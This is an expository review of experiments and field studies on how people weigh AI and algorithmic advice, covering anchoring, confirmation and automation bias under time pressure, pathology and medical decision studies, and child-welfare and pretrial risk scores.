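Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their hypothesis by asking online participants to predict demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants showed the expected bias towards a fixed weight, which raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced error by 25 per cent. In a third, error fell by 34 per cent when an intervention steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to depart from the algorithm.

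The method works only if people can judge how valuable their private information is. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied people who checked facts with the help of an AI system, and found that they responded too little to its confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they underestimated the AI. A manager with this problem might add 40 units because of a vague rumour about a competitor, even if she knows exactly which data the algorithm uses.

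Agarwal and Moehring conclude that the best policy in their setting is to let the AI decide when its confidence is high, and to give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. This would be risky where important inputs are missing, because the AI's confidence reflects only the data it receives. A program can classify an aircraft as hostile with high confidence because it can't process the radio call that shows otherwise. The policy may then take the case away from the one person who has the missing fact.

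### A prompt about what the model lacks

Telling people what information a model lacks does not necessarily improve their predictions. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight features of each house and the prediction of a model that used only five of them. The researchers had withheld from the model the number of full bathrooms, the heating type, and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12, which provided the main results.

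One group received no prompt about these unobservables, a second received one only at the start, and a third received one at the start and again with every house. The repeated prompt said that the model did not have access to "the information highlighted in yellow" and listed the three features. It added, "You may want to take this into consideration as you make your own prediction."

The repeated prompt changed how participants made their predictions. When Holstein and colleagues tried to reconstruct participants' answers from only the model's prediction and the three withheld features, the mean squared error was lower by almost half with the repeated prompt. The drop came entirely from participants who had spent a lot of time browsing houses online, many of whom otherwise put little trust in the model. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish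 when they saw the repeated prompt.

A better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better predictions. On average, participants' predictions were $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's. Their advantage was $17,466 without a prompt, $15,560 with the single prompt and $20,226 with the repeated prompt, but neither prompt changed accuracy significantly.

Among less experienced participants, the single prompt seemed to increase errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have reduced trust in the model without showing people how to use it more effectively. One experienced participant who had seen the single prompt cited the missing information as a reason to ignore the model altogether. But the evidence of harm is weak. The estimated increase was 0.035 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.018, at the edge of statistical significance. The standard error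 is probably too small, because the analysis accounted for differences between houses but not between participants, each of whom made 12 of the predictions.

Information about the algorithm's inputs helped in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment but not in the house-price experiment. One likely reason is that the house-price participants rarely neglected the withheld features. They had only eight features to consider and received 12 rounds of feedback, and 80 per cent of them, across all three groups, mentioned using at least one withheld feature. A prompt might help more when people have hundreds of features and no feedback. The prompt may also have failed because it identified the missing facts without explaining how to combine them with the model's prediction.

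The type of heating shows why it is difficult to combine a model's prediction with information the model lacks. On its own, heating type was one of the best predictors of price in the full dataset. But adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for the rating of materials and finish, because the model's other features already captured most of the same information. A person who learns that the model leaves out heating may add its full value to the predicted price and so count much of it twice. Holstein and colleagues found no sign of this, and only 4 per cent of participants mentioned heating. However, 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type, so participants had little reason to think about it.

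*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a user who imperfectly combines private information with an AI recommendation. It shows that the benefit depends partly on what the AI adds to what the user already knows. Overlapping evidence also matters in the other direction, since a fact the AI lacks is valuable only to the extent that the AI hasn't already inferred it from something else.

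Participants also saw the missing facts as numbers and labels. In many jobs, the person has only an impression. A child-welfare worker, for example, may notice how a caller sounded and know that the risk score can't include it. The experiment did not test whether a prompt helps people use such impressions. A prompt might even lead to worse decisions if the impression reflects a stereotype.

### Noticing a gap without filling it

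Prompts rely on people correcting for the gaps they notice. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, tested this in an exercise at a Delft University of Technology campus in The Hague. Of the 24 participants, 21 were experienced crisis analysts or decision-makers, and three were students. They worked in three groups, each responsible for a fictional country with an epidemic, and had to decide which districts should receive treatment centres.

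The researchers adapted data from the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa and introduced two gaps. First, they split the infection figures for each country's worst-affected district among the analysts. In one country, this district had 5, 20, 125 and 160 cases in successive months, and its total of 310 was the highest of 14 districts. Each analyst's file contained only one of those months for that district, alongside complete figures for the other 13 districts. An analyst who relied on a single file would have ranked the district fifth at best, and last if the file covered either of the first two months. Second, only one person in each group had the number of beds at each treatment facility, while everyone else had an empty column.

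All three groups noticed that their infection files differed, but none noticed that one member had the missing bed figures. Conflicting numbers may be easier to notice than missing ones. An empty column also looks normal to people who work with crisis data, and 58 per cent of the original entries lacked detailed capacity figures.

Analysts noticed the infection gap but did not fix it. Combining the files would have been enough, and some analysts suggested this early on, but each group ended up using one member's file for its maps and tables. One group told the others about the problem, yet all three presented results based on incomplete data.

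The analysts had two and a half hours to prepare, then one hour with the decision-makers to place the treatment centres. The decision-makers asked whether the data were trustworthy, and the analysts told them about some of the limitations. But nobody insisted on correcting the figures, and the groups went on to discuss where the centres should go. Paulus and colleagues blame urgency and a wish for harmony within the groups. Both explanations are plausible, but every group had a deadline, so the exercise cannot show how much time pressure contributed.

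In the final stage, Paulus and colleagues tested for confirmation bias. Each participant saw one-sentence summaries of ten new datasets and chose which to request in full. Five of the datasets supported the group's choice of priority district, for example by stating that many health workers there were infected, and five contradicted it. The 17 people in the analysis requested an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 contradictory ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011).

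Paulus and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which incomplete data create a false belief and confirmation bias then preserves it. The exercise provides evidence for each part, but it does not show whether incomplete data strengthen the bias, because every group had incomplete data. People who had reached their decision from complete figures might have favoured supporting datasets just as much. In that case, the missing data would have made the bias more harmful, because it would preserve a mistaken belief, but not stronger.

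The preference for supporting datasets may also have a practical explanation. Participants had just decided to send treatment centres to the district, and knowing how many of its health workers were infected would help them run those centres. The summaries had already revealed what each dataset found, so a request for the full version does not show which side of the argument a participant wanted to hear. A better test would have hidden the findings and asked participants to choose between sources, or would have asked them how each summary changed their view of the district.

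### Choosing not to look

In the Delft exercise, people were willing to look at the missing data but didn't assemble them. Others may avoid information on purpose. Momsen, Bachler and colleagues tested this in *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?*, an online experiment with mostly student participants. Participants chose which of ten customer orders a machine with limited capacity should produce, and earned more for a better selection. A free decision aid offered a high-scoring set of orders, but they had to click on a symbol to see it.

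All participants knew that the aid existed and what it was for, so omission neglect could not explain leaving it closed. In one experiment, participants' choices affected only their own earnings. Some could open the aid from the start, and others only after making a first choice. If people avoid advice that might show they were wrong, those who had already chosen should have opened it less often. In a second experiment, the choice of orders also affected another person's earnings, and there were two aids, one for each person's benefit. The participant could see one of them and had to click to reveal the other.

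| Who was affected | Hidden aid | Participants who opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant only, before a first choice | For the participant | 148 of 203 (73 per cent) |
| Participant only, after a first choice | For the participant | 185 of 218 (85 per cent) |
| Participant and another person | For the participant | 75 of 119 (63 per cent) |
| Participant and another person | For the other person | 76 of 150 (51 per cent) |

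Participants opened the aid more often after making their own choice, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that people avoid advice to protect a first answer. It doesn't rule the idea out, either. Trying the problem alone may have taught participants how hard it was, and they had little reason to be proud of which customer orders they chose. A doctor who has already given a patient a diagnosis has more to lose by looking at a second opinion.

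The second experiment provides some evidence of avoidance. When the other person's aid was already visible, 37 per cent of participants left their own closed, although opening it was free and could have increased their earnings. Momsen and colleagues suggest that these participants were avoiding the temptation to act selfishly. Following the visible aid would have given each person €3.20, whereas following the hidden one would have given the participant €5.60 and the other person €0.40.

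Participants who left their own aid closed earned an average of €2.31 and left the other person with €1.94. Those who opened it earned €4.19 and left the other person with €0.99. This difference is consistent with resisting temptation, but generous people may have been less interested in an aid for their own benefit. Others may have thought one recommendation was enough. The low rate of opening the other person's aid does not prove avoidance either, because a participant who did not care about the other person would have had no reason to open it.

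Click rates can't distinguish users who avoid information from those who are indifferent to it, but they help distinguish both groups from users who overlooked that it was missing. If a screen states that information is missing and offers it for free, a user who had overlooked the gap should open it. A user who prefers not to know can still leave it closed, and a more prominent notice would only make it clearer to her what she is avoiding.

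## Experiments with time limits

Time pressure might strengthen some forms of bias and weaken others. People often assume that it worsens all three biases, because someone short of time falls back on what she already believes, checks less, and doesn't consider what evidence is missing. But a deadline might also leave her less time for the slow refutation of unwelcome arguments that Edwards and Smith found. To measure the effect on each bias, researchers have to give people the same task with different amounts of time.

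Most experiments of this kind measure how closely people follow advice or how often they are right. Neither measure shows whether people under time pressure reinterpret contrary evidence or overlook missing evidence, so there is little direct evidence for the claim about assimilation bias or omitted-evidence bias. There is more evidence on confirmation bias, some of it from work without algorithms. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2007 study by Ask and Granhag of how criminal investigators judge the reliability of witnesses. Under time pressure, the investigators were more likely to rely on their existing beliefs than on outside information. An experiment on legal judgements also found more confirmation bias under time pressure. However, Salman and colleagues found that time pressure did not significantly increase software testers' use of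 confirmatory tests.

### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long.

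Each participant judged 20 image patches alone, then judged the same 20 two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In each round, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

The researchers measured reliance with a version of weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. Reliance averaged 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. Participants' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the timer and 3.63 with it.

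To study false confirmation, Rosbach and colleagues selected cases in which the participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the participant's final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final one was more than five points wrong. They compared the gap between the first estimate and the AI's with the gap between the final estimate and the AI's. Each extra point of initial disagreement left the final estimate about 0.61 points further from the AI's. This coefficient was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. The researchers had expected time pressure to increase confirmation bias, but concluded that time pressure seemed to reduce it, perhaps because hurried participants accepted the AI's advice whether or not it agreed with them.

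However, the weaker link may just be the increase in reliance measured in another way. Suppose a pathologist always moves 35 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate. If she starts at 40 and the AI estimates 60, she ends at 47, leaving 13 points, or 0.65 of the original 20-point gap. If the AI estimates 50, she ends at 43.5, and again 0.65 of the gap remains. Her coefficient is 0.65 even though she treats close and distant advice alike. If the timer makes her move 44 per cent of the way, the coefficient drops to 0.56, even though she had no confirmation bias to reduce.

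The drop could also be due to chance. The two coefficients have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, so the difference of 0.09 has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The researchers did not test whether this difference was significant.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce their main coefficient, so they also compared the weights that participants gave to close and distant advice. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's had a weight of 0.25. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The figure of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, because the influences of two nearly identical estimates are hard to separate. The researchers also filtered the two sets of cases differently, requiring the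 AI and the participant to share an error only for the close cases.

They did not make this comparison separately for timed and untimed images. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI, but it does not show how time pressure affects confirmation bias.

### More weight on the AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examines automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. Its participants, images and time limits match those of the 2024 paper, so the two papers appear to analyse the same experiment. The second should therefore not count as independent confirmation of the first.

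To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted decisions in which a participant started on the right side of the threshold but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 decisions, or about 7 per cent. Correct advice led participants to fix a wrong answer in only 29 decisions, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced their average error. The 7 per cent understates the risk when the AI is wrong and the person is initially right, because many of the 560 decisions did not meet both conditions.

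Of the 38 cases, 19 occurred with the timer and 19 without it. The average error was 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with so few cases and errors that varied widely, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

For anchoring, they estimated how much weight the final judgements gave to each source:

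| | Participant's first estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No timer | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Timer | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Giving the AI more weight under time pressure may be good judgement. The timer raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but it had no effect on the software. If a pathologist and the AI make independent errors, both with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 0.5. If haste raises the standard deviation of the pathologist's errors to 17 points, the best weight rises to 0.56. Participants increased the weight they gave the AI by about the same amount, from 0.41 to 0.48. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the timer and 12.2 with it, so the advice may have offset much of the error that haste added, though the study was too small to establish this.

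Like acceptance rates, the weights may not measure influence. A pathologist who never saw the AI's estimate would still seem to give it weight, because her second judgement and the AI's estimate both depend on the true percentage. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the errors in her two estimates and the AI's are independent, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. This analysis would give her first estimate and the AI's a weight of 0.42 each. If haste raised the standard deviation of her errors to 17 points, the AI's apparent weight would rise to 0.47.

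The real participants probably used the AI, since their accuracy improved. To find out how much they used it, and whether the timer affected that, the researchers would need a comparison group that judged the images twice without the AI.

### Whichever opinion came first

Two other experiments seem to contradict each other. In *Deciding fast and slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers saw a program's prediction from the start and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. Those with 25 seconds were more likely than those with 10 to reject the program's wrong predictions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the other experiment, by Cao and colleagues. People did counting and spatial reasoning tasks, and saw the AI's recommendation only after making an initial decision.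 With more time, they were more likely to give up their own answer and accept the AI's.

Less time made people follow the AI more in one experiment and less in the other. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people in both experiments anchored on whichever opinion came first. This would also follow from sequential-sampling models, in which a hurried person collects less evidence and so depends more on their starting point.

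| Task | Opinion that came first | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting students' results | The program's | People kept the program's answer more often |
| Counting and spatial reasoning | The person's | People kept their own answer more often |
| Judging witnesses | The investigator's | Investigators relied more on their own beliefs |
| Estimating tumour cells | The pathologist's, two weeks earlier | Pathologists seemed to rely more on the AI |

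The first three results support this reading, while the pathology experiment seems to contradict it. The pathologists may have forgotten their first estimates after two weeks and 20 images, so the AI's estimate, which was on the screen beside the image in the second round, may have been the first opinion they had. This explanation is plausible, but if researchers can decide afterwards which opinion counts as first, the theory can explain almost any result.

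The comparison also involves different tasks and different people. A better test would use one task, vary both the order and the time limit, and record how often people kept the first opinion. Swaroop and colleagues varied both in an experiment on choosing medication. Under time pressure, people answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before making an initial decision than when they saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. These results are useful to a designer but don't show which opinion people kept.

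### Following good advice is not necessarily anchoring

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, the economist Jason Collins (2025) objects to calling the workers' behaviour in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment a bias. The researchers told the workers that the program was 85 per cent accurate, and chose practice examples on which it was right that often. In the main task they reversed eight of its 36 predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58 per cent. The workers had good reason to trust the program, but the researchers counted their trust as an error.

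The false claim greatly changes what a worker should do. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that a student will pass, and the program, whose errors are independent of hers, predicts that he will fail. If the program is right 85 per cent of the time, her confidence that he will pass should fall to 41 per cent, so she should accept the program's prediction. If she knew that it was right only 58 per cent of the time, her confidence should fall only to 74 per cent, so she should keep her own prediction.

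In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues withheld three useful facts about each student from the program, such as hours of study, but showed them to the workers. Workers without the program did better on the cases it got wrong, which the researchers took as evidence that anchoring does harm. Collins points out that this was bound to happen unless the workers who had the program ignored it completely. Those workers did much better on the cases it got right. Across versions of the task, changes that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow correct advice, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

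Collins also doubts the evidence that more time helped. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, reported only one statistical test, and found an effect that seemed barely significant. Even if the effect is real, it would not necessarily mean that people were overcoming a bias. An unbiased worker can learn more about a student in 25 seconds than in 10, so with more time she will more often have good reason to disagree with the program.

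Collins's criticism does not rule out anchoring, because some workers may have stayed closer to the program's answer than even 85 per cent accuracy would justify. To detect this, researchers would need to tell people the program's true accuracy and work out how often an unbiased person would follow it within each time limit. Collins argues that people usually rely on an AI too little, since they often do worse with its help than it does alone.

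### Recommendations and information under pressure

Some experiments keep the time limit constant and vary what the software displays. In the missile experiment that Cummings described, operators had to decide quickly which missile in flight to redirect to a new target. One version of the software ranked the missiles and recommended one. Another removed the unsuitable missiles and let the operator choose from the filtered list. When the recommendation was wrong, operators who received it made worse decisions than those who used the filtered list.

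The experiment compared displays, so it is evidence that a recommendation can lead people to check less, but it doesn't show that the deadline caused this. A filter can also fail by removing the best missile, and that mistake may be harder to notice.

Mastrianni and colleagues compared similar kinds of support in simulated medical emergencies. They asked 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each of the 12 cases came with a recorded report of about a minute and a half, and participants had to answer within 30 seconds of its end. In some cases they had no support. In others, a display summarised the findings as the report went on, and in half of the cases it also gave recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

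The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone (0.79 to 1.98), which was not a significant improvement. But the two kinds of support did not differ significantly, so the study does not establish that adding recommendations is better than providing the summary alone.

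The timing of the answers also makes it unlikely that the recommendations caused all of the improvement. The displays with recommendations and those with only a summary worked in the same way until the report ended. Yet among answers that participants chose during the report and never changed, 64 per cent were right in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55 per cent in the cases with only a summary. Some of the gap arises because the 64 per cent leaves out wrong answers that participants corrected after seeing a recommendation. But there were only 16 of these, and including them would lower the figure to about 61 per cent. Chance or differences between the cases may explain the rest.

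Wrong recommendations seldom overturned a correct answer. Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave a wrong final answer in 34. In 26 of the 34, they had already chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. In six they had not yet chosen, and in only two they abandoned a correct answer. The 26 cases are false confirmations but, as in Rosenbacke's study, it is unclear whether the advice did any harm.

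Participants also kept most of their wrong answers when the advice was right, correcting 15 of 66. This fits the idea that people under pressure stay with the first opinion, which in this case was their own. It may also help explain why wrong advice did so little harm here but misled operators in the missile experiment, who chose from a ranked list and so saw the software's preference before forming their own.

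However, every participant in the emergency study had a time limit, so their reluctance to change may have had nothing to do with time pressure. The limit may not have been very demanding, since they ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions. They were also experts, and 12 of them said they ignored the recommendations.

### The cost of checking

A time limit can affect how much evidence people find as well as how they use it. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues asked 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, to answer 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge. The participants then answered the same questions with a search engine for medical papers, which they could use for three, six or nine minutes per question.

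| Time pressure | Correct from own knowledge | Correct with search engine |
|---|---|---|
| High | 31 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Medium | 35 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Low | 36 per cent | 65 per cent |

The search engine seems to have helped much less when participants felt short of time, and those who reported high pressure more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The pressure levels ("high", "medium" and "low") are participants' ratings of the time they were given, not the three assigned limits. Someone who cannot find an answer is likely to say she needed longer, so difficult questions may have caused both the wrong answers and the feeling of pressure. Participants had already done slightly worse on the high-pressure questions before they used the search engine. Comparing results by assigned limit would avoid this problem.

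The study doesn't show that haste made anyone's search more one-sided, because a person who stops early may simply have read less. Participants were less confident in their answers under high pressure, which suggests that many of them knew they were missing evidence. If haste had made them forget what they had not read, their confidence should have fallen less.

The effect of a time limit is likely to depend on how long it takes to check an answer. If a check takes 20 seconds, people can finish it within a 25-second limit but not a 10-second one. If it takes five seconds, they can finish it within either limit, and if it takes five minutes, within neither. Researchers who compare these two limits could therefore find a large effect in one task and none in another, even if the participants are equally prone to bias.

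A 2017 systematic review by Lyell and Coiera considered whether automation bias depends on multitasking and task complexity. Human factors researchers had mostly associated the bias with multitasking, which leaves people less time and attention for each check. But, as Rosbach and colleagues explain, it also occurs in people who have only one task, so the difficulty of verifying the software's output may contribute to it. If so, giving people more time may help little if checking is still laborious, and making checks easier may help even with the same deadline.

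The effort of checking may also explain why time pressure increases reliance on software in some experiments and reduces it in others. People in a hurry may use whichever answer is easiest to reach. Reading the AI's estimate was easier for the pathologists than assessing hundreds of cells again, while participants in Cao and colleagues' experiment found it easier to keep an answer they had already given than to work out whether the AI's was better. A clinician with three minutes may find it easier to rely on memory than to read several papers.

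This account fits the pathology results without assuming that the AI's estimate counts as the first opinion. But it is also an after-the-fact explanation, and none of these experiments measured how much effort each answer took. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same deadline and order of opinions, and varying only how easy the advice is to verify. If the first opinion is what matters, easier checking should make little difference.

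### Timers and real pressure

A countdown limits the time for each case, but pathologists more often have a pile of specimens to get through. With an hour for 60 images, a pathologist can spend ten seconds on an easy one and five minutes on a hard one, and bias can affect how she divides the time. Participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment took longer to decide when the AI contradicted them. A pathologist who does the same will recheck disagreements and pass quickly over the cases in which she and the software have made the same mistake. An experiment that gives her ten seconds for every image cannot detect this, so it may underestimate how much false confirmation a heavy workload causes.

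A time limit also does not always create stress. Van der Vegt and colleagues distinguish a deadline from time pressure, which people experience only when the deadline makes them feel short of time. Their participants reported more stress under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues did not measure stress, but the nearly identical confidence ratings give little sign that their timer unsettled anyone. They acknowledge that fatigue, emotional state and relations with colleagues also affect clinicians at work, and that their participants had no patient waiting for the result.

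The emergency study came closer to real conditions, with trained providers, spoken reports and findings that arrived one at a time, but each participant worked alone at a computer and treated no patients. An operator aboard a warship would also have to listen to other people, track other aircraft and face the consequences of her decision. Those demands could make her stick to the briefing or defer to the software, and experiments with a countdown give little basis for predicting which.

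## Field studies of systems in use

Child-welfare agencies in many US counties use risk scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Workers "screen in" a report when they send it for investigation and "screen out" a report when they take no further action. They are deciding about real families, a situation most experiments cannot reproduce. But outside an experiment, nobody controls whether a score is right, and the agency may never find out whether it was.

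### Caseworkers who see the score last

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed what caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, said to each other while making these decisions. The county filmed 52 team meetings, and the researchers obtained usable transcripts of 41, covering 207 reports. They used open coding, drawing themes from the caseworkers' remarks instead of starting with fixed categories. They coded the transcripts twice, independently, and used written memos to resolve disagreements.

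Each team read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached an initial decision. Some teams, chosen at random, then saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The model behind the score used 460 predictors from child-welfare and public-benefit records, but nothing from the new report. Because the score came after the initial decision, the transcripts include a judgement made without it, which field studies usually lack.

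When the score matched their decision, caseworkers acknowledged it and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question it. When it disagreed, they usually kept their decision and explained the score away, arguing that it gave too much weight to old history or to a particular factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 on the grounds that the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both changes were towards investigation.

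The caseworkers accepted that the score of 19 was not a malfunction, but they took it as a sign of a long file instead of a child in danger. This is the closest that field evidence comes to showing assimilation bias, though whether it was a bias depends on whether the caseworkers were right.

Caseworkers also ignored scores in the middle of the range, which they found useless for a yes-or-no decision. One team that was unsure about a report took its score of 8 to reflect their own uncertainty. But children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal within two years, while those with a score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but caseworkers discussed only the score, so they may have mistaken a fairly low risk for a moderate one.

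Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions (β = −0.02, p = 0.72), which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This is weak support because caseworkers who never saw a score would still investigate high-scoring families more often if their judgements and the model's scores reflected the same dangers. A true absence of association would therefore suggest that the judgements and scores reflected different things. The estimate is also imprecise. With a standard error of 0.04, the odds of investigation at a score of 20 could be anything from about a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1.

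### What workers know and what they guess

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a similar tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since 2016. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

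The workers often had relevant facts that the tool lacked. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father's record, but the call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the family. Workers also discounted high scores that they attributed to "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each new report can raise the score even if the child is in no danger.

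However, workers' beliefs about the tool were only partly right. The county told them little about how it worked, to stop them from manipulating its inputs, so they tried to guess the scores and discussed them with each other. Many concluded that larger families got higher scores. Extra parents and alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but extra children lowered it. One call screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then saw the score rise after adding new allegations.

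Workers also followed scores for reasons unrelated to trust. Some feared that managers would notice if they overrode the tool too often, and they found it tedious to write the explanation required for overriding the highest scores. One call screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, but the researchers saw her switch from screening out to screening in because the score was high. An interview alone would have missed this, and a log would have recorded it as acceptance of the advice.

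### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the Allegheny tool was introduced, it displayed some incorrect scores because database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made in 11,802 cases.

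Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. The tool also flagged the highest-risk cases, which workers could screen out only with a supervisor's approval. Workers screened in 66 per cent of all flagged cases, but 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

These figures show that workers didn't follow the tool blindly, but not that they recognised its errors. A worker who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern. Among families with a displayed score of 13, she would investigate those that should have scored 18 more often than those scored correctly, because their histories are worse.

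Comparing cases with the same correct score but different displayed scores is more informative. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) did this in a follow-up, using a regression that also accounted for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. The odds that a case was screened in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A low score is unlikely to make anyone more worried about a family, so these cases probably differed in ways that the regression did not account for. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the fault did not affect cases at random.

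They also found slight automation bias in workers' responses to the flags. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of screening in, although the estimate was uncertain, and a missing flag reduced the odds by about 20 per cent. But some of this effect may come from the approval rule, because workers may follow a flag they don't believe to avoid asking a supervisor for approval.

The workers had the means to catch errors because they could open the original records, had time to read them, and had learned the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch errors as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child-abuse hotline followed scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without them. That finding doesn't show which group made better decisions. *How to Train a (Bad)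 Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that US caseworkers average less than two years in the job, so an agency can soon lose the people who know how to work without a score.

### Judges who depart from the score

Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence, most of it from the United States. A judge may see things that the score omits, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but she also sees things that predict little, such as a defendant's demeanour. The algorithm's data include neither kind, so relying on information the algorithm lacks doesn't by itself make her decision better.

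In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendation. Like the acceptance rates in experiments, the 70 per cent doesn't measure how much the recommendations influenced the judges' decisions.

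The trial compared judges who had the tool with judges who didn't, so it can't show whether judges were right to depart from the tool's recommendations. Testing that requires comparing the judges with the tool alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison and found that the tool would have made more errors than the judges, mostly by recommending unnecessarily harsh decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a more sophisticated algorithm could do better than judges, reducing crime in simulations by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people.

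Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions using only recorded data. The model captured the judges' usual habits but left out anything unrecorded that they had noticed about each defendant. If those observations had been useful on balance, the model should have done worse than the judges, but it did better. The judges' departures from their habits therefore seem to have reflected more noise than useful information.

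That average can hide skilled individuals. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some judges use extra information well while others are misled by it.

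Other departures look more like bias. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from sentencing recommendations in ways that gave black defendants longer sentences, which could reflect selective adherence. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the workers' decisions produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

### Missing facts or a protected belief?

Caseworkers who reject a score often argue, in effect, that the algorithm lacks information about the family. This was true in Douglas County, where the score used nothing from the new report, but it was equally true of the scores caseworkers agreed with. The missing report is a reason to doubt a score of 2 as well as a score of 19, and a family with few records may get a low score because the agency knows little about it. Caseworkers who raise the objection only against scores they disagree with risk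 false confirmation from the scores they agree with.

This one-sidedness is suggestive but not conclusive. A team that has already decided to screen out a report has no reason to dispute a low score, because rejecting the score wouldn't change the decision. The harm would come if the low score made the team more confident, which the transcripts don't measure.

Some of the explanations were also factually wrong. One caseworker suggested that a score was probably low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the Douglas County tool did not use criminal records. The mistake shows that caseworkers could find a plausible explanation for a score without knowing what had produced it, though their decisions may still have been right.

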